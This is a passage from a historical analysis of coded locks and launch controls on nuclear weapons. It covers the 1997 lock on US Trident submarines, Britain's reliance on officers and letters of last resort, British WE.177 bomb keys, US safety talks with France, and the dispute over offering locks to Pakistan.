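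Most of the report is still secret. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes what the government has released. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that Nunn later co-founded.) Cheney asked the committee whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out an authorized order reliably and on time. He also asked whether it was desirable and feasible to put coded control devices on nuclear weapons at sea, and to fit all nuclear weapons with devices that could destroy them after launch.

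The committee had working groups on security, technology and risk reduction. It heard from authorities outside the government, had people challenge its findings and took account of dissent. The technology group considered electronic locks with cryptographic codes for every nuclear weapon system at sea.

According to Lyman, the committee recommended that the Navy lock a critical part of each missile submarine's launch system in an onboard safe that the crew could not open until someone off the submarine sent the combination. Cheney endorsed the committee's findings and ordered the services to comply.

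Lyman also says that the committee considered the danger of a rogue submarine crew as an argument for the safe and judged it "fallacious". By his account, it wanted the safe because the end of the Cold War had made a small loss of readiness acceptable and because the new code would give the captain a second assurance that an order was genuine. This may be right, but the relevant parts of the report are classified, and Lyman was a submariner writing for other submariners. The committee's reasons matter less than he suggests, because a safe that the crew cannot open stops a rogue crew whatever the reason for installing it.

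The idea of destroying missiles in flight seems to have made less progress. Both the Air Force and the Navy had objected that an enemy might learn to trigger the devices, and NTI found little public information about what the committee recommended or whether anyone acted on it. The safe avoided this problem because it gave an enemy no new signal to imitate.

### A safe that opens only with the order

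The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, a broad study of American nuclear forces, took up the recommendation. President Clinton approved its results on 15 September 1994, according to a second article from the Naval Submarine League. A week later the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release* (1994) announced that all nuclear weapon systems, "including submarines", should have coded control devices by 1997. Clinton then turned Cheney's instruction into a presidential directive.

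Lyman lists the conditions that the Navy's strategic weapons office set for any device. It could not delay a launch, make the missiles less reliable, or change the length or format of the launch message. Crews still had to be able to test and maintain the system, fire test missiles while carrying armed ones, account for their keys, and jettison a missile in an accident. The device had to work with both types of Trident missile and leave unchanged the equipment that the United States shared with Britain. UK Defence Journal notes that British crews can still launch without a code from higher command.

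These conditions turned most of the Navy's old objections into engineering requirements. The engineers met them by moving the captain's key to a new safe with two locks that share the same combination. Opening either lock opens the safe, so the crew can still get the key if one jams, but the second lock doesn't help if the combination is wrong.

A team from shore sets the combination, working in two groups that each know only half of it. When an order arrives, the crew works out the combination from what Lyman calls the "PAL value" in the message. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, helped develop the method.

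| Step | Before October 1997 | Since October 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Crew reads the forces, targets and timing from the message | Same |
| Authentication check | Crew compares the message with a sealed authenticator under two-person control | Same |
| Captain's key | In the two-person safe with the authenticators | In a separate safe that the crew cannot open |
| Opening the key's safe | Crew has everything it needs on board | Crew derives the combination from the launch message |
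| Assurance that the order is real | Authenticator | Authenticator and a combination that works |

The crew derives the combination during the other preparations, so the new step need not add to the total time. Different organizations create and distribute the authenticators and the combinations, which come together only at the highest levels of command. A forger would therefore have to get into both systems.

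The launch message to submarines did not have to become longer, which suggests that it already contained the unlock code. Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020) describes a single launch order that contains both authentication and unlock codes and goes directly to submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Minuteman crews had been receiving an unlock code with their orders since about 1978. If the submarines' message included the same code, submarines may have been receiving it for nearly twenty years with nothing to unlock. In that case, there would have been little basis for the fear that a submarine would get the order but not the code.

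NTI cites secondary sources that date the completion of the work to 1996 or 1997. Lyman says the Navy installed the system in every missile submarine in the summer of 1997 and put it fully into effect on 1 October. About a year later, he reported that it had worked as designed in exercises and test launches.

The code in this system opens a safe containing a key that the launch system needs, which makes it a form of launch-enable code. It does not unlock the warheads, or even the individual missiles, so it would not protect a stolen Trident warhead. Popular accounts still often call the system a PAL. UK Defence Journal, for example, credits "permissive action link technology" with keeping control of American Tridents in the president's hands.

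The safe also offers limited protection against the crew, who have tools and weeks at sea to force it open. Lyman does not say how long it would hold. Still, a captain who wanted to launch without an order would now have to break into it in front of people he needed to persuade that the order was real. Before 1997, he could have opened the old safe with one other person's help.

### What the end of the Cold War changed

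The Navy could have locked up the captain's key decades before it adopted the new system. Combination locks existed long before 1962, when American planners intended to put the arming plugs for some weapons in Europe in safes.

A delayed or failed launch came to seem less serious. The committee reported in 1992 that the threat of a massive surprise attack had almost disappeared. Defense Secretary William Perry tied the changes of 1994 to "the changed political situation at the end of the Cold War" and the smaller role of nuclear weapons. A commander who had refused a lock because he expected war now had less reason to refuse it. If, as Nunn believed, the risk of unauthorized launch had stayed the same while the risk of war fell, the lock was as useful as before and its drawbacks mattered less.

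The Navy did not volunteer, though. Cheney gave the order after Nunn threatened to take the decision away from the Pentagon, and Clinton repeated it. The end of the Cold War made the Navy's objections easier to overrule, and the design then resolved most of the technical ones.

### Bombs, depth charges and cruise missiles

In 1990 some experts were more worried about the Navy's new cruise missiles than about its submarines. The Navy was putting nuclear Tomahawks on many of its smaller ships, which gave more sailors access to nuclear weapons. Surface ships also lacked some of the safeguards of missile submarines, whose whole routine was built around the launch procedure.

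The government dealt with most of this problem by removing the weapons. In September 1991 Cheney ordered all tactical nuclear weapons, including the depth charges and the bombs on carriers, off surface ships and attack submarines and away from the land bases of naval aircraft. In 1994 the Clinton administration ended the surface fleet's ability to carry nuclear weapons. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks, Part II*, the nuclear Tomahawk remained available for submarines until the Obama administration retired it.

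The United States has since debated a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy. Trachtenberg's *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (2026) supports it against critics who object to its cost and fear that it would distract the Navy from conventional warfare. If the Navy puts the missile on attack submarines, crews that have not carried nuclear weapons for years would need a launch procedure, and the government would have to decide again whether that procedure should require a code from shore.

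## Britain's decision to rely on officers instead of codes

British missile submarines carry the same Trident missile as American ones. Since 1997, American captains have needed a code from shore to get at their launch keys, while a British crew can launch with what it has on board. Britain also put no coded locks on the bombs it built for its own aircraft, and it retired the last of those bombs in 1998. For years, though, British forces also worked with weapons that belonged to the United States, and they accepted American control over those.

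### American weapons in British service

Many of the nuclear weapons Britain offered NATO in the early 1960s were American. *Labour policy and the nuclear inheritance*, a chapter of an official history of the British deterrent, counts four squadrons of Canberra light bombers in Germany and three of Valiants in Britain. All 72 aircraft carried American nuclear weapons under dual-key arrangements, and eight Valiants and four Canberras stood at high readiness. NATO's supreme commander needed the British government's specific agreement to use them, so both London and Washington had a veto.

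President Kennedy's 1962 directive covered the American weapons for these squadrons. He had rejected a narrower option that would have exempted British aircraft and missiles based in Britain. But he could order locks only for weapons that the United States owned, and over the next fifteen years the Royal Air Force (RAF) switched to British bombs for most of its nuclear missions.

*A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Walker, 2019) traces the change through papers in the National Archives. Buccaneers with British bombs replaced the Canberras in Germany in the early 1970s, and Jaguars later replaced Phantoms that had carried American bombs. Walker gives practical reasons. Fitting American weapons to the Jaguar would have delayed its nuclear role by about eighteen months, and a mixed stock would have required two sets of custody rules. The change also meant that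 the squadrons' weapons were no longer subject to American codes, whether or not anyone intended this.

The British Army kept its American missiles, first Honest John and then Lance, and the United States fitted coded locks to the warheads of both. By the late 1970s, a British artillery crew in Germany would have needed an American code to fire a nuclear missile, while an RAF crew nearby would not have needed one to use its nuclear weapons.

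### The key to the WE.177

Britain's WE.177 bomb entered service with Vulcan bombers in September 1966. Its versions ranged in yield from half a kiloton to about 450 kilotons, and Britain had 270 of the bombs by 1977. Earlier British bombs had fissile cores that crews stored separately, as the first American ones did. The WE.177 had a sealed warhead, so Britain began storing complete weapons about ten years after the United States did.

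In March 1964 the committee in charge of the bomb's development decided to fit a lock to the ground control unit, which ground crews used to arm the weapon before flight. The lock blocked access to the unit's switches. According to Walker, it was meant to prevent an irregular detonation or "dudding", in which someone leaves the bomb unable to explode.

The BBC program *Newsnight* made the RAF's arrangements widely known in November 2007. Smith (2007), in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, credits the discovery to Susan Watts, the program's science editor. Until 1998, RAF crews armed their nuclear bombs by turning a bicycle-lock key. WSWS (2007), a socialist news site, repeated *Newsnight*'s finding that the bomb itself had no other security. The bicycle lock was probably the one the committee had chosen in 1964.

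The phrase "no other security" needs some qualification. According to Walker, the bomb needed at least five separate inputs or actions, plus the right electrical power and release conditions from the aircraft, to give its designed yield. A thief with both the bomb and the key would have had to imitate those signals. These requirements did little to restrain an RAF crew, though, because a crew with a working aircraft would meet them all on an ordinary bombing run.

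The lock's main weakness was that it needed a metal key, which cannot be sent by radio. Many American weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks in 1981, and those were also unsophisticated, but a distant headquarters could keep the combination to itself and radio it when the weapon was needed. A key has to be near the bomb already when a war starts, or the bomb is useless, so the people who guard the bomb usually end up guarding the key as well.

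Around 1970 the Royal Navy was putting WE.177s aboard the carriers Eagle and Ark Royal and the cruisers Blake and Tiger. It planned for each ship to keep its "strike enabling keys" and the tables for authenticating orders in a safe inside another safe, under the two-person rule. Officials wanted these procedures to secure political control over the release of the weapons and asked the defence secretary to approve them, though Walker thinks the general election of June 1970 may have caused a delay. As on American submarines before 1997, everything the crew needed to use the weapons would have been on board.

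Britain sent some of the bombs to risky places. It moved sixteen to its air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus in the winter of 1968–69, and by Walker's account the base stored WE.177s until its last resident Vulcan squadron left in January 1975. British nuclear bombs were therefore probably on the island when Turkey invaded in July 1974. During the same crisis, the American defense secretary learned how many of his own weapons lacked locks. In 1982 four ships of the Falklands task force sailed with live WE.177s. As they neared the South Atlantic, the navy moved all the weapons to the two carriers, Hermes and Invincible, which had armored magazines deep in their hulls. In both cases Britain relied on guards, armor and distance to protect its bombs.

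### What the ministries argued about

Most of the disputes over the WE.177 in the 1960s concerned its yield and cost. In 1962 the chief secretary to the Treasury wanted to cancel it. The Air Ministry wanted a yield of 300 kilotons, while Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, thought anything above 10 kilotons was unsuitable for the battlefield. The Labour government's defence review then delayed orders for years, and the RAF did not receive its low-yield version until 1970, eleven years after it first asked for a new bomb.

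Vic Macklen, a senior nuclear official at the ministry, said in 1977 that there had never been "any positive UK Government policy on theatre nuclear weapons". Officials had got what they could past ministers case by case. A coded lock had few supporters in such a system because it would have added cost and perhaps delay to a weapon that was already late. Even the simple lock of 1964 seems to have been part of a safety requirement that held up the first deliveries. The wish to save money may therefore explain the lack of codes on the RAF's bombs just as well as trust in officers does.

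When Britain did tighten control, it changed the rules for giving orders. Before Buccaneers took WE.177s to Germany, the defence secretary, Lord Carrington, agreed that NATO's supreme commander should be reminded that he needed specific British permission to use them. Britain had also promised to consult the West German government first if there was time, and engineers installed a hotline between London and Bonn for this. These rules settled who could give an order, but they could not physically stop a crew from ignoring them.

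The RAF had one strong argument against a code held in London. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, a paper by a retired rear admiral who had been a senior nuclear policy officer at the Ministry of Defence, writes that before Britain had missile submarines, the head of RAF Strike Command could release nuclear weapons "in extremis". Without the code, he would have been in the same position as an American general who had advance permission to use a weapon he couldn't unlock. From 1969, however, Britain always had a missile submarine at sea that could retaliate even if the government had been killed. The RAF's bombs were no longer needed for that purpose, yet they kept their simple keys for another 29 years.

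### The prime minister's order

Only the prime minister can order a British nuclear launch. In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies to decide if he or she is killed. According to Gower, military officers have no formal part in the decision beyond advising whether the options are technically possible.

Once the prime minister has chosen an option, staff draft a message giving the date and time of launch and the designators that identify the targets to the submarine's weapon system. The prime minister authenticates the message, and two authorized operators then handle it together at every stage. They send it by several radio routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating nuclear attack on Britain.

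Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode the message. Each uses a separate set of cryptographic material that matches one used by the operators who were with the prime minister. The submarine then moves to a firing position, and the captain turns a key to give permission.

This procedure uses a good deal of cryptography, but only to convince people that the order is real. The missiles can be launched without it. An American crew that believed a false message should still be unable to open its safe, but a British crew would have no such obstacle, so preventing a launch would depend entirely on the judgment of the two officers.

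Two other British practices can look like locks but are not. Since 1994 the missiles have had no targets loaded, but the crew can load them from information already on board. The submarine on patrol is also normally at several days' notice to fire. Gower explains that the long notice is a political signal of restraint and that nothing physical prevents a faster launch.

### Letters of last resort

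Gower states that the system has no PALs, "either physical or electronic", because of Britain's policy of last resort. The policy covers an attack that kills the prime minister and any deputies and leaves nobody able to send an order. For that case, each prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for the captain of each missile submarine.

Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes the task that awaited Andy Burnham when he became prime minister in July 2026. The chief of the defence staff and other officers brief the new prime minister and bring draft letters, which the prime minister can use or ignore, and a shredder for the unused drafts and notes. The finished letters go into what one former captain called a safe within a safe, and the navy destroys the previous prime minister's letters unopened. David Cameron, who took office in 2010,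 asked John Major, prime minister from 1990 to 1997, how he had approached the letters. A helicopter later lowered Cameron onto a submarine so he could see the safe that held his own.

No prime minister's letter has become public. Scholars think the prime minister has four main choices: retaliate, do not retaliate, take instructions from an ally such as the United States, or let the captain decide. Gower argues that the letters deter an enemy whatever their instructions, because the enemy cannot rule out an order to retaliate.

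The captain must first establish that the government has gone. Gower calls this process long and exhaustive but gives no details. In 1983, under the procedure for the earlier Polaris missiles, the captain was first to open a letter from the navy's commander-in-chief. It told him to open the prime minister's letter if there had plainly been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all British naval communications had been silent for four hours. Another long-reported check is whether BBC radio is still broadcasting.

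Britain has a better argument against a code than the US Navy had, because a British crew already has its order in a sealed letter from the prime minister, kept in a safe on board. If the crew also needed a code from shore, the letter would be useless in the one situation for which the prime minister wrote it.

Sealing the code inside the letter would be a partial remedy, since the captain could get at his key only after opening the letter. But everything would still be on board, so the protection would be only as good as the safe and the people watching it. The change would have some value because it would add an obvious act of disobedience to any improper launch, but no one in London would be able to prevent one.

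### What ministers say about codes

British governments have rarely discussed this subject publicly. In March 1995, six months after the Pentagon announced that American submarines would get coded control devices, Lord Kennet asked in the House of Lords whether British Tridents would have them too, and whether they would be under exclusively British control. Lord Henley, a defence minister, declined to comment in detail but said the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, 1995).

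According to UK Defence Journal, the government revealed in 2007 that its weapons had no PALs. *Newsnight* described submarines' ability to launch without central control as deliberate policy, and contrasted Britain with the United States, Russia and France. The next year the Cabinet Office helped with a BBC radio documentary, *The Human Button*, which made the last-resort procedure public.

Recent ministers have returned to saying little. Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2026) reproduces a Commons exchange from February in which the minister Luke Pollard said that "only the Prime Minister can authorise the firing" of British nuclear weapons. This describes who has the right to order a launch, and would be true with or without a lock. UK Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026) contains a written answer of 17 July in which the Ministry of Defence declined, on national security grounds,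 to say how it secures the deterrent, and did not mention codes. Gower's paper therefore remains the clearest recent account from someone who worked on the system, though he wrote it after leaving the ministry and does not speak for it.

### Whether the officers can be trusted

The British system assumes that officers will not fire without an order and will not refuse a proper one. A dispute in the comments published with Gower's paper called the second assumption into question. Robert Forsyth, who had been second in command of a Polaris submarine, disclosed that he and his captain had agreed before a patrol not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. If an order arrived while the BBC was broadcasting its usual programs, they would pause, and might break radio silence to ask.

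Gower called this insubordination and "a clear breach of their orders and the trust placed in them". He said British forces had for generations honored the principle that "military leaders do not subvert their democratic political leadership", and he thought officers who objected should have resigned. Forsyth answered that it was proper for him and his captain to discuss their duties, since he might have had to take command. As he remembered it, colleagues unwilling to fire at all had asked not to serve in missile submarines, and none had resigned.

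To someone who holds Gower's principle, a coded lock could seem unnecessary and insulting, because it implies that a captain might disobey. But Forsyth's story weakens the case for relying on that principle as a safeguard. Two carefully chosen officers set their own conditions for obeying a launch order, and the government did not know for decades. A lock would not have changed that, since it can prevent a launch but cannot make anyone carry one out. Still, a government that failed to detect a private agreement not to fire has no strong reason to think it would detect a private agreement to fire.

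A captain and his deputy can stop a launch by themselves, but to start one on their own they would have to deceive or recruit the officers who authenticate the message and the people who operate the missiles. The US Navy also made this argument, but it is limited in both cases because a disciplined crew tends to believe its captain.

Forsyth and Gower also disagreed about the law. Forsyth argued that a captain who obeys an unlawful order can be guilty of a crime, and that he cannot judge the order without knowing the targets. Gower replied that not knowing the targets relieves the captain of responsibility. The government's position is closer to Gower's. In Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Submarines* (2020), the defence minister James Heappey, asked how captains on patrol could determine whether an order was legal, said that legal advice contributes to the prime minister's decision and that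 the captain must confirm that the order meets the authentication process. The government therefore checks legality in London before sending the order, and the captain checks that the order is authentic.

Selection does not guarantee good conduct in smaller things either. Forces News' *Navy officers sacked after discussing top secret submarine information during affair* reports the court martial of two respected officers who had served on missile submarines and emailed each other classified details of submarine movements. Being careless with secrets is very different from being willing to start a war, but the case shows that officers who pass the navy's checks can still break a basic rule of their service for personal reasons.

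### A small force close to its enemy

Britain's small nuclear force strengthens the case for relying on officers. The United States had about a hundred Minuteman crews on duty at any time, while Britain usually has one submarine on patrol. If every crew carried the same small risk of an unauthorized launch, the American risk would be about a hundred times greater. A submarine launch also needs many more people than a Minuteman launch did. And Britain can select and watch a few captains more closely than the United States could watch hundreds of launch officers.

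The small force also makes a missing code more damaging. If the only British submarine on patrol failed to receive its code, Britain would have no deterrent, whereas an American president who lost contact with one submarine would still have other submarines, bombers and silos. Washington, like London, was vulnerable to surprise attack, but American forces had airborne command posts and headquarters spread across a continent from which someone might still send the code. Britain has far less room to hide a second or third holder of the code.

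Gower also writes that in more than fifty years the communications system has never failed to deliver a test firing message when the government demanded one, which weakens the case against codes. If the system is that reliable, adding a code to the prime minister's order would do little to hinder a launch in nearly every imaginable crisis. The exception is an attack that destroys both the government and its means of sending messages. Britain has chosen to keep the ability to retaliate after such an attack, and in return it relies on its crews' loyalty throughout every patrol.

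Relying on officers is defensible for the submarines, but much harder to defend for the bombs in Germany and Cyprus and on ships. Those bombs were not meant for retaliation after the government had been destroyed, and they could more easily have fallen into other hands, so a code held in London would have suited them well.

Britain is buying twelve F-35A fighters that can carry nuclear weapons, according to the Croatian newspaper report *Velikoj Britaniji se trese tlo pod nogama u NATO-u* (Večernji list, 2026). If they carry American B61s, RAF pilots will once again depend on an American code, while submarine crews will still need none. If Britain ever builds its own bomb for the F-35As, it will have to decide again whether a key is enough or the bomb also needs a code.

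## American lock technology offered to France and Pakistan

The United States considered sharing its lock technology with France and Pakistan. Unlike the American B61s that the RAF may carry again, French and Pakistani warheads belong to the countries that built them, so an American lock would have gone into a weapon that another government might one day want to use against Washington's wishes. The United States explained the general principles to the French. After long debate, it gave the Pakistanis fences, helicopters and training instead of lock technology.

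### The safety talks with France

France tested its first bomb in 1960, and for the rest of that decade American policy was to give its nuclear program no help. President Nixon changed that policy in 1970 after meeting the French president, Georges Pompidou. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, which draws on declassified American documents, France asked that year to resume the nuclear safety talks it had broken off in the 1960s. American officials agreed partly because they hoped to learn more about the French arsenal.

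Nixon approved limited talks in March 1971. The administration then had to win over the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had pressed for the first locks a decade earlier. That November, Secretary of State William Rogers forwarded a letter setting out what the two sides could discuss (Rogers 1971, *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*). The Americans could not share Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, or Formerly Restricted Data, which covers matters such as their storage and safety.

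The second restriction made talks about safety awkward. American officials could explain the principles of PALs but not the details, although the Wilson Center notes that a loophole seems to have let some details through. The principles alone were useful, because an engineer who knows that a coded switch can interrupt the arming circuit, and that it should sit deep inside the weapon and allow only a few wrong tries, has a good idea of what to build.

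The talks began in June 1972. By April 1974, Donald Cotter was the Pentagon official reporting on them. As a Sandia engineer, he had helped American officers in Europe work out how to store the first lock codes. In June 1975, President Ford let the talks continue under the limits Nixon had set, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*.

### Negative guidance

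"Negative guidance" was at least proposed, and the declassified documents connect it with warhead design. French scientists would describe their work, and American scientists would tell them when they were on the wrong track. Popular accounts often say that France got its locks this way, but the documents don't connect the method with locks.

In the summer of 1973 the French defense minister, Robert Galley, asked for negative guidance on the "trigger", the fission stage that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. French designers had three approaches and wanted help choosing one. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr 2011) quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling Galley that the Americans could "critique what you are doing. We can say, 'That's the wrong way'".

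The Americans used this roundabout method because of the law. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger explained the problem to Galley at a September meeting, according to the record Kissinger received from his deputy (Scowcroft, 1973, *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*). Under the Atomic Energy Act, the president could share Restricted Data with an ally only if he determined that this posed no unreasonable risk, and only if the ally was making "substantial and material contributions" to the common defense under an international arrangement. After France left NATO's military structure in 1966, it was hard to argue before Congress that France met the second condition. Schlesinger thought the Americans could probably give negative guidance without breaking the law, but he called it "a delicate matter".

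The method was said to be legal because the Americans would only comment on another country's designs and would hand over none of their own. The distinction was thin, because an American who rejected two of three approaches had in effect told the French which one to use. Officials compared the method to the game of twenty questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of about a million.

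It is unclear when the Americans first gave such guidance. By the end of 1974 the idea was dormant. In 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department official close to Kissinger, told the French that the Atomic Energy Act stood in the way. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* advised Ford that help with warhead design would require a formal program approved by Congress, and recommended against it. But Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist who interviewed more than 100 former officials, concluded in 1989 that American scientists had given the guidance. He thought cooperation was probably closest under President Carter, whose decisions the documents do not cover. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the first Bush administration confirmed that the United States had shared some nuclear weapons information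 since 1972, but denied that this was illegal.

Galley told Schlesinger that France could either buy missiles from the United States, as Britain did, or play "the card of independence" and make everything itself. France had chosen independence but wanted American advice to avoid costly false starts. A lock built in France on principles the Americans had explained fitted this policy well, since it put no foreign parts in French weapons.

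### The control France adopted

France's system, *contrôle gouvernemental* (governmental control), separates the people who guard and unlock the weapons from those who would fire them. In *France* (2019), Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, collected what is publicly known about the system. He writes that a special unit of the Gendarmerie, the French military police, guards the warheads and must release them before aircraft can use them. The defense minister is responsible for the codes on the warheads, and someone on the minister's personal staff reportedly handles the coding. In a two-seat aircraft, the navigator unlocks a "government control" box and the pilot fires the weapon.

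Bruno Tertrais, an analyst who served on two official commissions on French defense policy, claims that "no weapon can physically be detonated without this code". He also says that French submarine captains have never been able to launch armed missiles on their own. If he is right, French warheads have the equivalent of a PAL, and France had a physical check on its captains long before the US Navy did.

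It is hard to tell how much of this came from the Americans. The general who described the minister's responsibility for the codes was chief of the armed forces from 1971 to 1975, the same years as the safety talks, so France may already have been using codes when the talks began. At a meeting in Paris in October 2024, French officials agreed that French safeguards had helped inspire the American fail-safe review of the early 1990s, but the European Leadership Network's (2025) summary of the meeting gives no evidence for this.

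France also relies on a general who answers directly to the president to inspect the control measures, under a decree published by the French Ministry of Defense (2007). The officials in Paris added that the Gendarmerie unit is outside the chief of staff's control and that members of parliament can question the people in charge.

Outsiders still cannot verify most of this because the details are largely secret, and a 2008 law lets the French government keep documents about making and handling nuclear weapons secret forever. Pelopidas points out that officials who describe the system are also trying to convince enemies that it will work and citizens that it is safe, so they have little reason to mention its failures. In one failure that did become public, a bomber pilot reportedly took off with a nuclear weapon in 1966 after a short circuit produced a false order. He ignored the first calls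 to return because they did not follow the correct procedure, and turned back only when he ran low on fuel. President de Gaulle's chief military aide later admitted that he had never told de Gaulle about the incident.

When Pompidou died in 1974, the interim president, Alain Poher, found that the medallion meant to hold the president's codes was empty. By one account, the strategic air forces received a message to ignore any order from the presidency, because nobody knew where the code was. The code was in Pompidou's safe, whose combination had changed the week before, and a locksmith from the intelligence services had to open it.

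### The American debate over Pakistan

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, and American officials discussed sharing security techniques with it soon afterwards. The Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons, and helping to secure them would have conflicted with that aim. The question arose again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as the United States prepared to invade Afghanistan and officials feared that the Taliban would seek Pakistani weapons.

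Many nuclear experts in the US government wanted to offer Pakistan PALs because they considered its arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* on 18 November 2007 (reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal*, 2007). Other officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. The Clinton administration had refused PALs to China in the early 1990s because of the same fear. The newspaper had known about the aid program for more than three years but had delayed publishing the story at the Bush administration's request.

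The lawyers settled the matter by finding that helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, even with purely protective equipment, would violate both American and international law. The main international obstacle was the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which forbids the recognized nuclear powers to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons. It recognizes only states that had tested a weapon before 1967, so Pakistan did not qualify. Because France did, Schlesinger had been able to tell Galley that he did not see the treaty as a major barrier.

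It is debatable whether a lock helps anyone "make or acquire" a weapon, since it adds nothing to the explosion. But engineers can't fit a lock deep inside a warhead without discussing the warhead's design, and a government with reliable locks may feel safer keeping more weapons ready to use. Harold Agnew, who had promoted the first American locks in 1960, dismissed the legal objections. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told the New York Times. He included Iran among the possible recipients.

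The Bush administration instead spent almost $100 million over six years on other kinds of security. It paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, fencing, surveillance systems and equipment for detecting nuclear material. It also trained Pakistani personnel in the United States and began building a training center in Pakistan, which was far from finished in late 2007. The program cost slightly less than one percent of known American aid to Pakistan since 2001. These measures can keep outsiders away from a weapon, but unlike a PAL, they do not prevent an insider who already has one from using it.

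Pakistan's Foreign Office played down the program, calling the New York Times report "distorted and exaggerated", according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). The ministry described the cooperation as "rudimentary training" with some basic equipment for catching smugglers, and said that Pakistan's "red lines" had always protected its own control procedures.

### The fear of a hidden switch

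Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might include a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapons. Many in the Pakistani military also believed the aid was really meant to find out where the weapons were and how to disable them.

These suspicions had some basis. American officials had hoped to use safety talks to learn about the French arsenal, even though France was an ally. The United States had designed the disabling features of its locks for its own custodians, but a Pakistani general could reasonably ask who else might be able to use them.

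Pakistan could easily have confirmed that the right code opened an American lock, but it would have been much harder to confirm that no other code did anything. Trying every code on a twelve-digit lock, at one a second, would take more than 31,000 years. Pakistani engineers could instead have taken the lock apart and studied its design, but American officials did not want to reveal the design because its secrecy protected American weapons. That secrecy would have made it impossible for Pakistan to trust the lock.

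Armed forces may therefore accept the idea of a lock and still refuse one whose maker they do not trust. The French case supports this, since France put codes on its weapons but insisted on making everything itself. Pakistan's case is weaker evidence, because the Pakistanis never had to refuse a lock after American lawyers ruled one out, and the report of their suspicions comes mainly from American officials. But President Pervez Musharraf's public position was consistent with those suspicions. "We don't allow any foreign intrusion in our facilities," he said in an interview two years before the report appeared.

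Pakistani officials have also said that the country developed its own coded controls. If so, Pakistan objected only to locks made by the United States. If the claim is untrue or exaggerated, Pakistani generals may have disliked locks of any kind, as many American officers did.

Outsiders cannot settle whether Pakistan built its own locks. Some accounts cite the New York Times article as evidence that it did, but the article does not mention Pakistani codes. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *No PALs For Paks* (2007) took the article as a definitive answer to a different question, whether the United States had shared its own locks. In November 2007 two American intelligence assessments concluded that Pakistan's arsenal was safe under conditions at the time. But Pakistan often would not show American officials where or how it used the equipment they had paid for, because that could reveal where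 the weapons were. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," said a former official who had worked on the program.

### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Pakistan feared having nuclear weapons whose locks another government controlled. Ukraine was in that position after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It had physical possession of the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile, but Moscow kept the codes and the command system, so Ukrainian officers could not readily use the weapons.

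Analysts disagreed about how long Ukraine would have needed to gain working control of the nuclear weapons on its territory. Some thought it could have done so perhaps within months, because its factories had built some of the missiles and its engineers understood their guidance systems. Others expected it to take much longer, since Russian laboratories had designed the warheads and Ukraine would have had to learn how to bypass the locks and then maintain the weapons without Russian help. A state that holds the weapons gives its engineers time to work on a lock that would stop a thief or a rogue crew. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in 1994, before either estimate was tested, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

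## Why some services accepted the locks and others held out

Ukraine inherited its locks along with the warheads. In the other cases, someone first had to propose a lock, and the armed forces usually had time to object. The table compares their objections, how these were answered, and whether a working control resulted.

| Force | Main objection | What answered it | Years from proposal to working control | Was the control real? |
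|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied forces in NATO | Few on record; allies mainly wanted the warheads and a say in their use | The prospect of locks made it easier for Kennedy to release warheads | About 4 on the official schedule (1960–64), up to 16 for some weapons | Yes, where fitted |
| American forces in NATO | Troops might hold weapons they could not fire | Kennedy's order, and codes that could go to the field early | Same | Yes, until a headquarters releases the codes |
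| Minuteman missiles | The code might not arrive after a surprise attack | SAC's plan to use fewer crews | About 14 (1963–77) | Only installed until 1977, real for crews since |
| American missile submarines | Radio contact was uncertain, and a large crew was already a safeguard | A code inside the launch order, a smaller Soviet threat, and orders from Cheney and Clinton | About 7 (1990–97) | Yes, for the launch key but not the warheads |
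| British bombs | Probably cost and delay | A simple key lock | About 2 (1964–66) | Weak, because the key stayed near the bomb |
| British submarines | A code would defeat the letters of last resort | Nothing | Never | No |
| French forces | Foreign parts in French weapons | Controls built in France | Unknown | Reportedly, but outsiders cannot check |
| Pakistani forces | A hidden "kill switch" | Nothing; American lawyers had ruled out the offer | Unknown | Pakistan claims to have its own codes |

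The Navy took seven years to accept the locks, counting from Senator Nunn's call for a review in 1990, or thirty-five, counting from Kennedy's order for NATO.

A control counts as real here if the people holding the weapon lack something they need to use it. Even then, it only delays them. According to Blair, experts assess every PAL and coded switch by how long it would take to bypass, and documents record that time for each one.

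### Orders from the top

Presidents twice ordered locks that a service did not want, and both times the military installed them. The Joint Chiefs objected to Kennedy's 1962 directive, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, but they drew up a schedule and carried it out. The Navy later met the Clinton administration's deadline for putting locks on submarines.

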